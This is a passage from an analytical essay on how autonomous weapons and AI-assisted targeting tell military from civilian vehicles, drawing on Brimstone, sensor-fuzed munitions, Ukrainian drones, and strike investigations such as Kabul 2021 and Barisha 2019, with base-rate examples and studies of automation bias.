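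It is hard to keep a laser on a fast vehicle in traffic, so the upgraded missile can also use laser and radar together. CSIS describes a test in which the later Brimstone 2 acquired a target moving at 70 miles an hour by laser and then tracked it by radar. In this mode a person still picks the vehicle, but the software has to keep tracking the right one, like the tracker that follows a pickup under a bridge.

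### The self-guided mode in Libya

The RAF first used Brimstone's self-guided mode in combat on September 15, 2011, more than six years after the missile entered service. NATO had found a large group of Libyan government armored vehicles near Sebha, far south of Tripoli. According to an earlier version of the Think Defence page, two Tornado jets fired 22 missiles at the vehicles, including 12 in a single salvo. The ministry counted seven or eight vehicles on fire and thought more had probably been destroyed or badly damaged. CSIS notes that no one reported civilian harm.

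People did much of the target selection in this attack, since they had identified the group as military and knew where it was. The missiles only had to select among the vehicles there, and the base rate of lawful targets was close to 100 percent before any radar switched on. The attack is good evidence that the mode can work in those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a road with mixed traffic. The count of burning vehicles also doesn't show where each of the other missiles went.

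Two weeks earlier, an RAF crew near Bani Walid had faced a harder target, a fast-moving pickup. According to CSIS's list of strikes, the crew fired a single Brimstone at it after seeing a "large rocket pod" on it. A person noticed the pod, which distinguished the pickup from a farmer's. Without the pod, the crew would have needed other evidence that the pickup was a military target.

The self-guided mode is still available. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement" alongside laser guidance for static targets and combined laser and radar guidance for fast-moving ones. Think Defence reports that the ministry said in October 2026 that clearances were in place for Brimstone 3 on Protector, Britain's new armed drone. Clearance to carry the missile doesn't determine which modes crews may use, or where.

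Marsh argues that Brimstone fits campaigners' definitions of an autonomous weapon because it can select a target after launch. The ministry's definition at the time excluded it by requiring something close to human understanding. Under the definition used here, whether Brimstone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on its mode. The same missile can be autonomous in one attack and laser-guided in the next, so a ban on Brimstone would be both too broad and too narrow a way to regulate the choice of mode.

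### Shells and bombs that search for armor

Several armies address the same Cold War problem differently, with an artillery shell or bomb that releases smaller "sensor-fuzed" munitions over an area. Each one descends under a parachute or on small wings, spinning so that its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. If it detects something that matches its target profile, it fires a slug of metal down through the vehicle's thin top armor. If not, it is supposed to destroy itself.

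The main types differ in their sensors. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, gives these details:

| | Number of submunitions | What they sense |
|---|---|---|
| **SMArt 155 (German shell)** | 2 | Heat, radar echoes and natural microwave emissions |
| **BONUS Mk II (Swedish-French shell)** | 2 | Heat and, by laser, the object's three-dimensional shape |
| **CBU-97 and its guided version, CBU-105 (American bombs)** | 40 | Heat and laser measurements |

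The makers describe these weapons as anti-armor. KNDS's *155 mm BONUS* says the shell detects and destroys stationary and moving armored vehicles, and that the French Army has used it in combat. According to Jenzen-Jones, BONUS treats an object as a non-target if it is too high, too low or too wide, or if its heat falls outside the target profile. These checks should exclude a house or a campfire, but they may not always exclude a truck with a hot engine and roughly the dimensions of an armored carrier.

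Jenzen-Jones concludes that most existing models of self-guided munitions have limited ability to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, although newer models do better. He takes this from a 2009 publication by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, a Swiss organization that works on mines and unexploded weapons. This general judgment includes no error rate for trucks or buses, so it supports caution more than any particular estimate of the danger. He also notes that some of these munitions may be designed to recognize a wider range of targets, including unarmored vehicles and even people.

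American forces used the CBU-105 in this broader way near Kirkuk in 2003. They dropped 16 of the bombs along a four-kilometer ridge that held Iraqi armor, artillery, unarmored support vehicles and troops. The airman who called in the strike praised the number of vehicles destroyed. Because an army held the ridge, a weapon that hit a supply truck instead of a tank would still have hit a lawful target, but the same behavior on a public road could kill a civilian truck driver.

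Each of the bomb's submunitions also has a ring of 16 smaller projectiles around its main slug to hit people and light vehicles nearby. A family stopped beside a tank is therefore in danger even when the sensor correctly identifies the tank.

Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2016) reports that the United States used to require foreign buyers of the CBU-105 to agree not to use it in civilian areas. This condition restricted where the weapon could be used instead of relying on its sensors, though concern about unexploded submunitions may have been just as important a reason for it. Human Rights Watch also documents a CBU-105 attack near al-Amar in northern Yemen in April 2015. The bomb's remains show that it was used there, but not what its sensors identified as a target.

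Treaty law barely regulates the target profile. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon if, among other conditions, it has fewer than ten submunitions, each weighs more than four kilograms, and each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object". SMArt and BONUS qualify, but the CBU-105 doesn't because it has too many submunitions and they are too light. The treaty doesn't require the single object to be military. A shell that reliably detected and hit one school bus would meet that condition, although using it that way would violate the rule of distinction.

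Jenzen-Jones argues for these weapons on the grounds that an army without them may fire many ordinary shells at the same tank, and most will land somewhere else. Two American artillery officers who used SADARM, a similar shell, in Iraq in 2003 wrote that commanders asked for it in place of massed artillery. American forces fired 108 of these shells and credited them with destroying 48 vehicles. If the alternative is a bombardment, civilians near the target may well be safer with a weapon that is not triggered by houses or empty ground.

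The argument is weaker when nearby civilian vehicles match the profile. An ordinary shell would hit one of them only by chance, but a searching munition aims for them. BONUS searches about 32,000 square meters, a circle with a radius of roughly 100 meters. At two look-alikes per square kilometer, the density in the earlier false-report example, that circle would contain an average of 0.06 look-alikes. Over a traffic jam, it might contain 20.

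Some Russian submunitions can reportedly work with an identification friend-or-foe system, which lets a weapon recognize its own side's vehicles by their reply to a signal. This helps prevent attacks on friendly troops but doesn't protect civilian trucks. A civilian truck has no device to reply with, so the system can't distinguish it from an enemy vehicle.

### Cars and motorcycles at the front in Ukraine

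The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* describes the SMArt shells that Ukraine has received. The war began with the columns of armor that these weapons were designed to destroy, but driving a tank toward the front became very dangerous. StrategyPage's *Artillery* credits sensor-fuzed shells and surveillance drones with forcing Russia to keep its armor away from the front line unless it was urgently needed. *Artillery* gives little evidence for how much the shells contributed, and cheap attack drones, mines and ordinary artillery surely mattered a great deal too.

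The Russian and Ukrainian armies now depend heavily on vehicles built for civilians. By 2025, Russian assault troops were regularly riding motorcycles, all-terrain buggies and ordinary cars toward Ukrainian positions. Russian units also use vans to move men and supplies. Ukrainian units have relied since 2022 on pickups, vans and SUVs, many of which volunteers bought second-hand elsewhere in Europe. Farmers, aid workers and people evacuating their relatives drive the same models.

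The soldiers use civilian vehicles mostly for practical reasons. A motorcycle is cheap and fast, and it can cross ground where a tank would be spotted and attacked from far away. Most of these riders are not pretending to be civilians, and as with the cargo trucks in Spider's Web, using a civilian vehicle doesn't in itself violate the law. Still, a weapon with a target profile based on armor will fail to recognize them, just as it would if they were disguised.

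A person watching video can easily tell that some of these vehicles are in military use. Two men with rifles riding a motorcycle across a field toward a trench are unlikely to be civilians. A closed van 15 kilometers behind the line is much harder to judge, because it could be carrying drone batteries to a unit or an elderly couple to a railway station, and the roads there have more civilian traffic.

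Brimstone may be in use in Ukraine as well, since experts believe Britain has supplied the first version. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the airpower researcher Justin Bronk calls it the nearest thing in that war to a fully autonomous weapon and says it can find and kill tanks "or other vehicles" in an area its operators assign. How much danger that poses to civilians depends largely on what "other vehicles" covers. If it means armored carriers, the missile has its original target profile, but if it means trucks, protecting civilians depends almost entirely on the choice of area.

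### What the "AI drones" choose

Companies and journalists use "AI-guided drone" for two different kinds of drone. The more common kind works much like the Switchblade. A pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, often a few hundred meters, where jamming or low ground may cut the radio link.

This tracker follows whatever patch of the image the pilot has marked, so it still works well when the enemy changes vehicles. It doesn't need a class called "tank" or "motorcycle". When Russian troops switched from armored carriers to buggies, pilots could use such a tracker on the buggies without retraining it. The software will follow a family's van just as well if the pilot marks one by mistake.

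In the other kind, the software finds the target. The Ukrainian company Saker said in 2023 that its Scout drone could recognize 64 types of Russian military object and had made some attacks without an operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. These claims come from a manufacturer and from Russia's enemy, and they don't establish how often either drone works this way or how often it is wrong. Strike videos don't help much, because a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the truck.

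If the 64 military types on the drone's list are all tanks, guns and launchers, it will miss much of what Russian troops now drive. If the list also includes the vans and cars they have taken over, the drone will recognize civilian vehicles too, even though those types are listed as military.

### Narrow and wide profiles

A made-up example shows why an army's switch to civilian vehicle models creates pressure to change the software's profile. Suppose a district contains 100 military vehicles and 400 civilian pickups and vans. At first, 80 of the military vehicles are armored and 20 are pickups and vans of the same models that civilians drive. After heavy losses, the army has only 20 armored vehicles and uses 80 pickups and vans. The software reports 90 percent of everything that fits its profile and, on an optimistic assumption, nothing else.

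| | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Armor only, before the change** | 72 | 0 |
| **Armor only, after the change** | 18 | 0 |
| **Armor, pickups and vans, before the change** | 90 | 360 |
| **Armor, pickups and vans, after the change** | 90 | 360 |

The narrow profile still protects civilians after the change, but it finds 18 military vehicles instead of 72. A commander who relied on it loses three-quarters of the detections, even though the sensor and software have no fault. The wide profile finds 90 military vehicles both before and after the change, and four out of five of its reports are wrong.

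Widening the target profile becomes more tempting as the enemy switches to civilian vehicles. Before the switch, adding pickups and vans to the profile would have brought in 18 military vehicles and 360 civilian ones, or 20 civilian vehicles for each military one. Afterward, it would bring in 72 military vehicles and the same 360 civilian ones, or 5 for each. The weapon would still mostly attack civilians, even though someone could present this as a fourfold improvement.

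Widening the range of targets may not take long, either. Army Technology says that crews can program Brimstone to engage objects with a particular radar signature, such as patrol boats, and Mulholland's 2006 briefing already listed ships and urban settings as future work for the missile's software. This flexibility is useful when the new target has a distinctive signature. An armed patrol boat may differ enough from a fishing boat on radar, but an army van is too similar to a baker's van.

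A compromise is to add profiles only for civilian vehicles that carry visible weapons. A profile for "pickup with rocket pod" would cover the truck at Bani Walid and, if the software recognized the pod reliably, would exclude most farmers' trucks. But it would also exclude the vans that deliver the rockets.

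## Do human observers do better?

Britain dealt with the insurgents' pickups by having a person choose the vehicle. People have some advantages over software. Soldiers recognized tanks more reliably than Maven did in the figures Bloomberg reported, and people beat the language models at matching two views of a vehicle in the South African road test. But a person looking down at an ordinary van has the same view of the roof as the software, and often has firm expectations about what is inside.

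Four American and NATO operations between 1991 and 2021 show how observers formed beliefs about a vehicle from what they saw. Officials and journalists investigated these operations because something had apparently gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often observers are right, but they are better evidence of how mistakes happen.

### Scud launchers in the desert

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from mobile launchers, long trucks that carry a missile and raise it to fire. The Scuds were a serious political threat because Iraq hoped to goad Israel into the war, though most senior American air commanders didn't think they were much of a military threat. American forces came under enormous pressure to stop the launches. They flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*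 (1992).

Crews often saw little more than a distant flash or a long shape on a display. A launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, which left an aircraft as much as 78 square miles to search. Rosenau (2001), in RAND's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, reports that patrolling crews saw a launch 42 times but located a target well enough to attack it only 8 times. When crews found a large vehicle in the right area, they often concluded that it was a launcher. Coalition crews reported hitting about 100 launchers.

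The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official American study, later found that most, and possibly all, of those 100 strikes had hit something else. According to the summary in a U.S. Department of Defense history of the Scud attacks, the aircraft had apparently struck decoys, other vehicles and objects with "Scud-like signatures". United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher, and many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. More than a year after the war, the Pentagon's spokesman said it still had no accurate count.

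The number of launchers that crews claimed to have destroyed should have raised suspicion. Before the war, planners thought that Iraq had 36 mobile launchers. That estimate proved too low, but crews were claiming nearly three times as many, and Iraq kept firing Scuds. An individual crew that saw a vehicle burn and reported a launcher had no way to notice the discrepancy.

The Pentagon argued that the hunt still worked, because launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterward. It may have, since launcher crews who have to hide from aircraft fire less often, even if the aircraft never hit them. But deterrence could reduce launches without observers identifying targets any better.

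A Scud launcher is military by nature and looks unlike anything a farmer owns, so this should have been one of the easier recognition problems. Jacques used a Scud in the desert as his example of a target for which false reports would be comparatively rare. The mistakes may also have killed civilians. In *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991), Human Rights Watch documented attacks on civilian tankers carrying oil to Jordan through western Iraq, where aircraft were searching for Scuds.

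### The refugee convoy near Djakovica

On April 14, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-16 pilot saw villages burning one after another near the town of Djakovica. Three dark green vehicles of the same shape were moving toward the next unburned houses. The pilot took them for troop carriers and inferred that the troops inside were setting the fires. Airborne controllers confirmed that Yugoslav army and special police units were operating in the area, and the pilot bombed the lead vehicle. Other aircraft joined in, and over about two hours they attacked vehicles at several points along 12 miles of road.

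Many of the people on that road were Kosovo Albanian refugees, traveling in cars and on trailers behind tractors. The bombs killed about 70 to 75 civilians and injured about 100. These figures come from the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), by a committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the ICTY prosecutor.

The controllers were right that security forces were burning villages in the area, but that was also why so many refugees were on the road. The fires made both military and civilian convoys more likely, so they were much weaker evidence about any given vehicle than they must have seemed from the cockpit.

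NATO's air operations center suspended the attack because a pilot who examined the road through binoculars reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles. Staff at the center had sent the pilot in a slower aircraft after noticing that the Yugoslav army did not normally travel in convoys of that size.

The committee concluded that the aircrews had not deliberately attacked civilians. It saw nothing unlawful in flying at about 15,000 feet to stay above Yugoslav air defenses, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell military from civilian vehicles from that height at several hundred miles an hour. Most of the attacking aircraft were F-16s in which one person had to fly and identify targets at the same time. The committee thought the crews could have benefited from descending earlier to look. It did not find the recklessness needed for criminal charges and advised the prosecutor not to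 open an investigation. As with the Galić judgment, a finding that conduct was not criminal doesn't show that the identification was careful.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

The observers over Kabul had far more time. On August 26, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of the Islamic State (ISIS-K) killed 13 American service members and well over 100 Afghans at the airport. The strike team then received more than 60 reports of imminent threats over a day and a half. A white Toyota Corolla was a recurring detail, but it did little to narrow the search because white Corollas were everywhere in Kabul.

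General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, gave an hour-by-hour account of a drone strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Up to six drones were watching a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. on August 29. Two men got out, met a third and received a bag. The drones followed the car for eight hours as it picked up another man with a bag, stopped at several addresses, and took on jugs and packages. Late in the afternoon it dropped off its passengers one by one and backed into a courtyard three kilometers from the airport. A man walked up to it. At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired a Hellfire missile, partly because the car was stationary and the team believed no civilians were nearby.

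The team read each of these events as part of a bomb plot. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, citing documents obtained by The New York Times, reports that analysts took one package for explosives because of its size and "careful handling". NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) notes that the military also claimed there was a secondary explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car had carried a bomb.

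The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization, Nutrition and Education International, whose office was one of the stops that had looked suspicious that day. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. McKenzie said the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. He still believed the first compound had been an ISIS-K site, because rockets came from there the next day, but accepted that the team had followed the wrong Corolla from the start. According to The Intercept (2021), the drones never tracked the right one.

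The Air Force inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports that he found "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law of war. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept what fits an existing belief. According to Janes, Said had "no reason to question the intelligence" itself and attributed the failure to how it was matched to a particular house and car.

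Bayes' rule shows how this can happen to careful people. In a made-up example, a white Corolla stopping at that compound has a 1% chance of carrying a bomb before surveillance begins. Analysts then see five suspicious things, and judge each to be three times as common with bombers as with other drivers. If the five are independent, the odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of 71%. But if each is really only 1.2 times as common with bombers, since aid workers also carry bags, visit offices and load jugs, the probability is only about 2.5%. Longer surveillance makes this error worse, because each new ambiguous event multiplies the odds again.

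Estimating such a ratio requires knowing how often ordinary drivers do the same things. McKenzie said the team had followed no other car so closely. If the drones had followed ten random white Corollas for a day, analysts might well have seen several of the drivers collect passengers, visit three or four addresses and carry something heavy to the trunk.

General Said warned against drawing wider lessons from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out under severe time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the case raises profound questions about the drone program's basic methods. Time pressure can't fully explain what happened, since McKenzie also stressed that the strike was not rushed.

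### The van at Barisha

Software played a part in an earlier case, but its role became public only in 2026. On the night of October 26, 2019, American special forces raided the house of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance aircraft were watching the house. The Maven software detected a vehicle on the road that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. This account comes from Katrina Manson's book on Maven, as related in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action.

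The vehicle was a van with three men inside. NPR obtained a redacted copy of the military's report on what happened next. At 11:26 p.m. the van reached an intersection where American forces had fought moments earlier and turned toward the compound, with ground troops about 344 meters ahead. It drove 165 meters down that road before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 meters in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on the unlit road. The aircraft then hit the van and fired again at the men as they fled. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost a hand and later part of the arm.

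The military says these men were combatants. Its spokesman, Capt. Bill Urban, told NPR (*Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants*, 2020) that a driver with no business there would have stopped and turned around after the warning shots, but this one accelerated toward the helicopter. The men then ran toward the compound without raising their hands, which the crew took as further "hostile intent". Central Command judged the allegations of civilian casualties "not credible". The Pentagon later opened a second review but has not released the result.

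Barakat says that the three had been working at an olive press, that the cousins were driving him home, and that they saw no warning. The investigators never spoke to him. The military found no weapons and withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. A pilot had reported secondary explosions and inferred that the van carried explosives, as the team in Kabul would two years later. The investigators could not establish what had exploded. The report's analyst recommended a secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command found no record that anyone had written one.

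On this evidence the men were probably civilians. The official case depends almost entirely on how they behaved after someone shot at them, and frightened drivers behave much like hostile ones. Dana Pittard, a retired general who thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves, also found the driver's reaction understandable. He said someone who sees a shot in the dark may just put a foot on the pedal and keep going.

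Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes a little further than the story supports. As far as anyone has reported, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People inferred that it was hostile from its direction and its failure to stop. The detection still mattered, because it drew a commander's attention in the middle of a raid to a van that nobody had been watching. The commander had no information about who was in it and very little time to get any.

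### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha is one incident, and Airwars tried to look at a larger number. Maven reached American special forces in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi's investigation, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares alleged American strikes there in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the figures:

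| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged U.S. strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Civilians killed (minimum)** | 25 | 79 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries** | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths came from a rise in the rate to about 0.52 per strike. Maven could have partly caused the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

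But the rules had also changed. Before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this requirement and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. An earlier article in The Intercept (2025) attributes a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed rules without mentioning AI. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians.

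The timing weakens the comparison further. Trump made the designation in March 2017, so the "before" period includes several months under the looser rules. The "after" period includes some time when Maven probably had no effect, because the operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it.

The figures therefore don't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, and The Intercept doesn't claim that they do. They are some evidence against the claim that AI made targeting more precise. If Maven greatly reduced mistakes in those years, other factors outweighed the reduction. Palantir, which builds Maven's main software platform, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply as published contains no figures.

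A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, carried out in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and its statements can be hard to reconcile. A U.S. official said Maven had helped find targets for strikes in February 2024. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike that month that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used" in the targeting.

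### A second look at the same picture

Many proposals for military AI rely on a person to check the software's suggestions. How much this helps depends on whether the image shows enough to tell a military object from a civilian one.

On the earlier road with armored carriers and civilian trucks, the software reported 80 carriers and 18 trucks as targets. A person reviewing the 98 images might approve 76 of the carriers and 6 of the trucks. The share of correct reports would then rise from 82% to 93% among those approved, because carriers and trucks look different enough for a reviewer to catch some of the software's mistakes.

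In the district where fighters use 20 of 1,000 identical pickups, a reviewer sees the same roofs as the software and on average can't raise the share of correct reports above 2%. A reviewer who rejects half the reports spares some families, but only because fewer attacks go ahead, and rejecting half at random would have spared as many. Experience doesn't help either, because it makes an analyst better at interpreting images, and nothing in these images distinguishes the fighters' pickups from the others.

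The review may also make everyone more confident. A commander who hears that the software flagged a truck and an analyst confirmed it could easily count this as two pieces of evidence, even though both judgments were based on the same picture.

### Trusting the machine too readily

Even when an image contains enough detail to tell a military object from a civilian one, a reviewer may not look for it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, or to overlook something because the machine didn't flag it, which psychologists call automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports fears that this bias could reduce human approval of targets to a formality, though officials have mainly blamed the Minab school strike on outdated intelligence.

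*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it as one or the other, and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their minds. The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

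The participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, although the researchers showed them pictures of what drone strikes do to civilians and urged them to take the task seriously. Trained crews might be better at resisting random advice. But such advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does a score for "military pickup" when military and civilian pickups are identical. If people defer to advice that contains no information, a confident score for an ordinary truck could sway them too.

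People can also trust machines too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of an army training area, with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might err raised their trust again, including where the detector didn't deserve it. So explaining the software's weaknesses can make reviewers more comfortable with it without making them better at catching its mistakes.

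A little experience with AI may be worse than none. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with suggestions from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course may therefore make military analysts more likely to rely too much on AI.

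Accurate numbers appear to help more. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) ran a simulated combat task in which 24 participants had an aid that identified friendly soldiers but could only answer "unknown" for everyone else. Participants who were told how reliable the aid was relied on it more appropriately than those who weren't. But the number also has to be relevant to the reviewer's decision. The same software could name pickups correctly 99% of the time while only 2% of its reports are lawful targets, and a reviewer told the first figure would trust it more than one told the second.

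Soldiers have made fatal mistakes of this kind outside the laboratory. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy anti-radar missile, and the British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had the authority to hold fire but little other information to check the classification against.

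Speed and volume probably have the same effect in target review. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." On a record day in 2022, an American corps used Maven to help pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine, an average of one every five and a half minutes over 24 hours. Several people shared the work, and many of the targets may have been obvious, but that pace leaves little time to make phone calls about a van that may not be a lawful target.

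### Waiting, asking and looking elsewhere

In these cases, people helped by noticing that something didn't fit and investigating, and seldom by seeing better. Near Djakovica, an officer who knew how the Yugoslav army usually traveled thought the convoy was too big and sent another aircraft to check. A system trained only to classify vehicles has no way to flag a convoy's size as unusual.

Extra time helps observers less when they use it to collect more of the same kind of evidence, as the team in Kabul did for eight hours. One of the buildings on the route was the office of an American aid organization. Knowing this would have given the team an innocent explanation for the stops, the jugs and the passengers. Finding out might have been difficult that week, because the government had fallen and threat reports were arriving all day, but more drone footage could not have shown who occupied the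 building.

Reviewing footage more slowly can still reveal details that observers missed. Said found that a child had been visible shortly before the strike, though nobody on the team had noticed, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). He acknowledged in Defense Mirror's *Deadly U.S. Air strike on Kabul Blamed on 'Execution Errors'* that he had weeks to review the same data that the team had to absorb as it came in. Careful review might have saved the children, who were visible, even if everyone had still believed that Ahmadi was a bomber because the footage didn't show his job.

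Waiting can also get people killed on the observer's own side. McKenzie feared that the Corolla could reach the airport in moments, and if it had carried a bomb, a long delay might have led to deaths at the gates. At Barisha the van was less than 200 meters from American troops when the aircraft fired, so a person there could ask questions but had hardly any time to do so. For people to catch mistakes, a force has to give them time and another source to consult, which may not be possible in a raid or an air defense battery.

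### Software that warns of a mix-up

Software can help detect mistakes as well as find targets. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, an American research organization that advises the military and has analyzed several thousand incidents of civilian harm. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), they distinguish harm to bystanders from harm to civilians whom forces mistake for a military target. A precision weapon helps with the first because it can hit a target without destroying the house next door. It doesn't help with the second, because the weapon is aimed at the civilians themselves.

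Misidentification may also be more common than official records suggest. Azmat Khan of The New York Times visited the sites of American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan for an investigation published in December 2021. In its records, the military cited misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites she visited, it was a major factor in 17% of cases, and those cases accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

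Lewis and Ilachinski propose four kinds of alert as a start. One would monitor the area around a target and warn the crew when other people appear. Another would compare the latest images with those planners used to estimate civilian harm, and flag changes such as extra cars beside a building. A third would recognize protected symbols like the red cross or red crescent. The fourth would warn of a "miscorrelation", for example when a civilian vehicle has taken the place of the one a crew had been tracking.

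The fourth alert best fits our example of the two pickups. If they pass under a bridge and come out in the opposite order, software that detected a scratch or a different dent could warn the operator that the tracker may have lost the fighters' truck. Matching vehicles across views is hard, as the South African test showed, but even an uncertain warning is enough reason to look again. The alert would only help if the operator had originally picked the right truck, though. The team in Kabul followed the same car all day, so an alert for swapped vehicles would not have gone off.

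An alert for people near the target might have made a difference in the Kabul strike. Lewis and Ilachinski examine the strike and think several of their proposals could have helped. A former Maven team member quoted by Kraus went further, claiming that the ten victims would have been alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That is possible, since reviewers later found partly hidden figures in the footage, and software can keep scanning a courtyard while human observers focus on a car. But it depends on whether the software would have detected those figures and whether a team convinced that it faced a bomb would have held fire. An object detector also would not have shown the team that Ahmadi worked for a charity.

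Alerts of this kind have an advantage over software that proposes targets because their false alarms cause delays rather than deaths. A crew that waits ten minutes because a dog looked like a child usually loses little, unless the threat is real and close. But crews would learn to ignore the alerts if too many were false, as the students ignored the detector after it failed.

If the software gives no alert, a crew may take that as proof that no civilians are present and stop looking for them, which is another case of automation bias. The crew therefore needs to know how often the software misses people, especially those under trees, behind walls or inside the vehicle.

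## What information beyond the image could settle the matter?

The strike team in Kabul might have learned from a phone call to the aid organization what hours of drone footage could not show. Two trucks may look identical from above while the people around them behave differently, talk about different things on the phone and have different official records. Such information can move the probability that a truck is a lawful target away from the base rate when a better camera can't. How far depends on the kind of information and its age.

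### What each kind of evidence shows about use

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone firing from the truck** | Military use at that moment | Until the fighters stop and leave |
| **A mounted gun** | Someone has equipped the truck for fighting | Until someone removes the gun |
| **Men loading weapons** | Military cargo | Until they unload it, perhaps an hour later |
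| **Movement** | A link to a place or to other vehicles | As long as nobody loses sight of the truck |
| **An intercepted call** | What the speaker believes, plans or pretends | Until the plan changes |
| **A report from a person** | What that person saw or heard | From the sighting, which may be days before the report |
| **A record** | The owner of a truck, or the past function of a building | Often years for a building, but it says little about a truck's use today |

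Gunfire from a truck is the clearest sign that it is a lawful target. Loading a truck is more ambiguous, because a crate of ammunition looks much like a crate of vegetables from a few kilometers away. A handheld gun is weaker evidence than a mounted one, since farmers, guards and police carry rifles in many war zones.

What a movement means usually depends on other information, such as what the places along the route are used for. A truck that drives from an ammunition depot to a trench is probably supplying the trench. But if analysts are only half sure that the first building is a depot, following the truck for eight hours won't make them any surer.

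Intercepted calls and informants can reveal plans that an image can't show, such as that the army intends to collect a truck the next day. But a caller can be mistaken or lying, and an informant may have a grudge against the driver. Someone also has to connect the voice to a phone and the phone to that truck.

### Adding evidence to the 1,000 pickups

In the district where fighters use 20 of 1,000 identical pickups, an image that shows only the model leaves a 2% chance that any one truck is theirs. Suppose a drone can also look for machine guns, and it reports a mounted gun on half the fighters' trucks and on 0.1% of the others. It would flag 10 of the fighters' trucks and, on average, about one civilian truck, perhaps carrying a drilling rig that looks like a gun from above. A pickup with an apparent gun therefore has about a 91% chance of being one of the fighters'. The drone is 500 times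 as likely to report a gun on a fighters' truck as on a civilian one, and this likelihood ratio raises the odds from 1:49 to 500:49.

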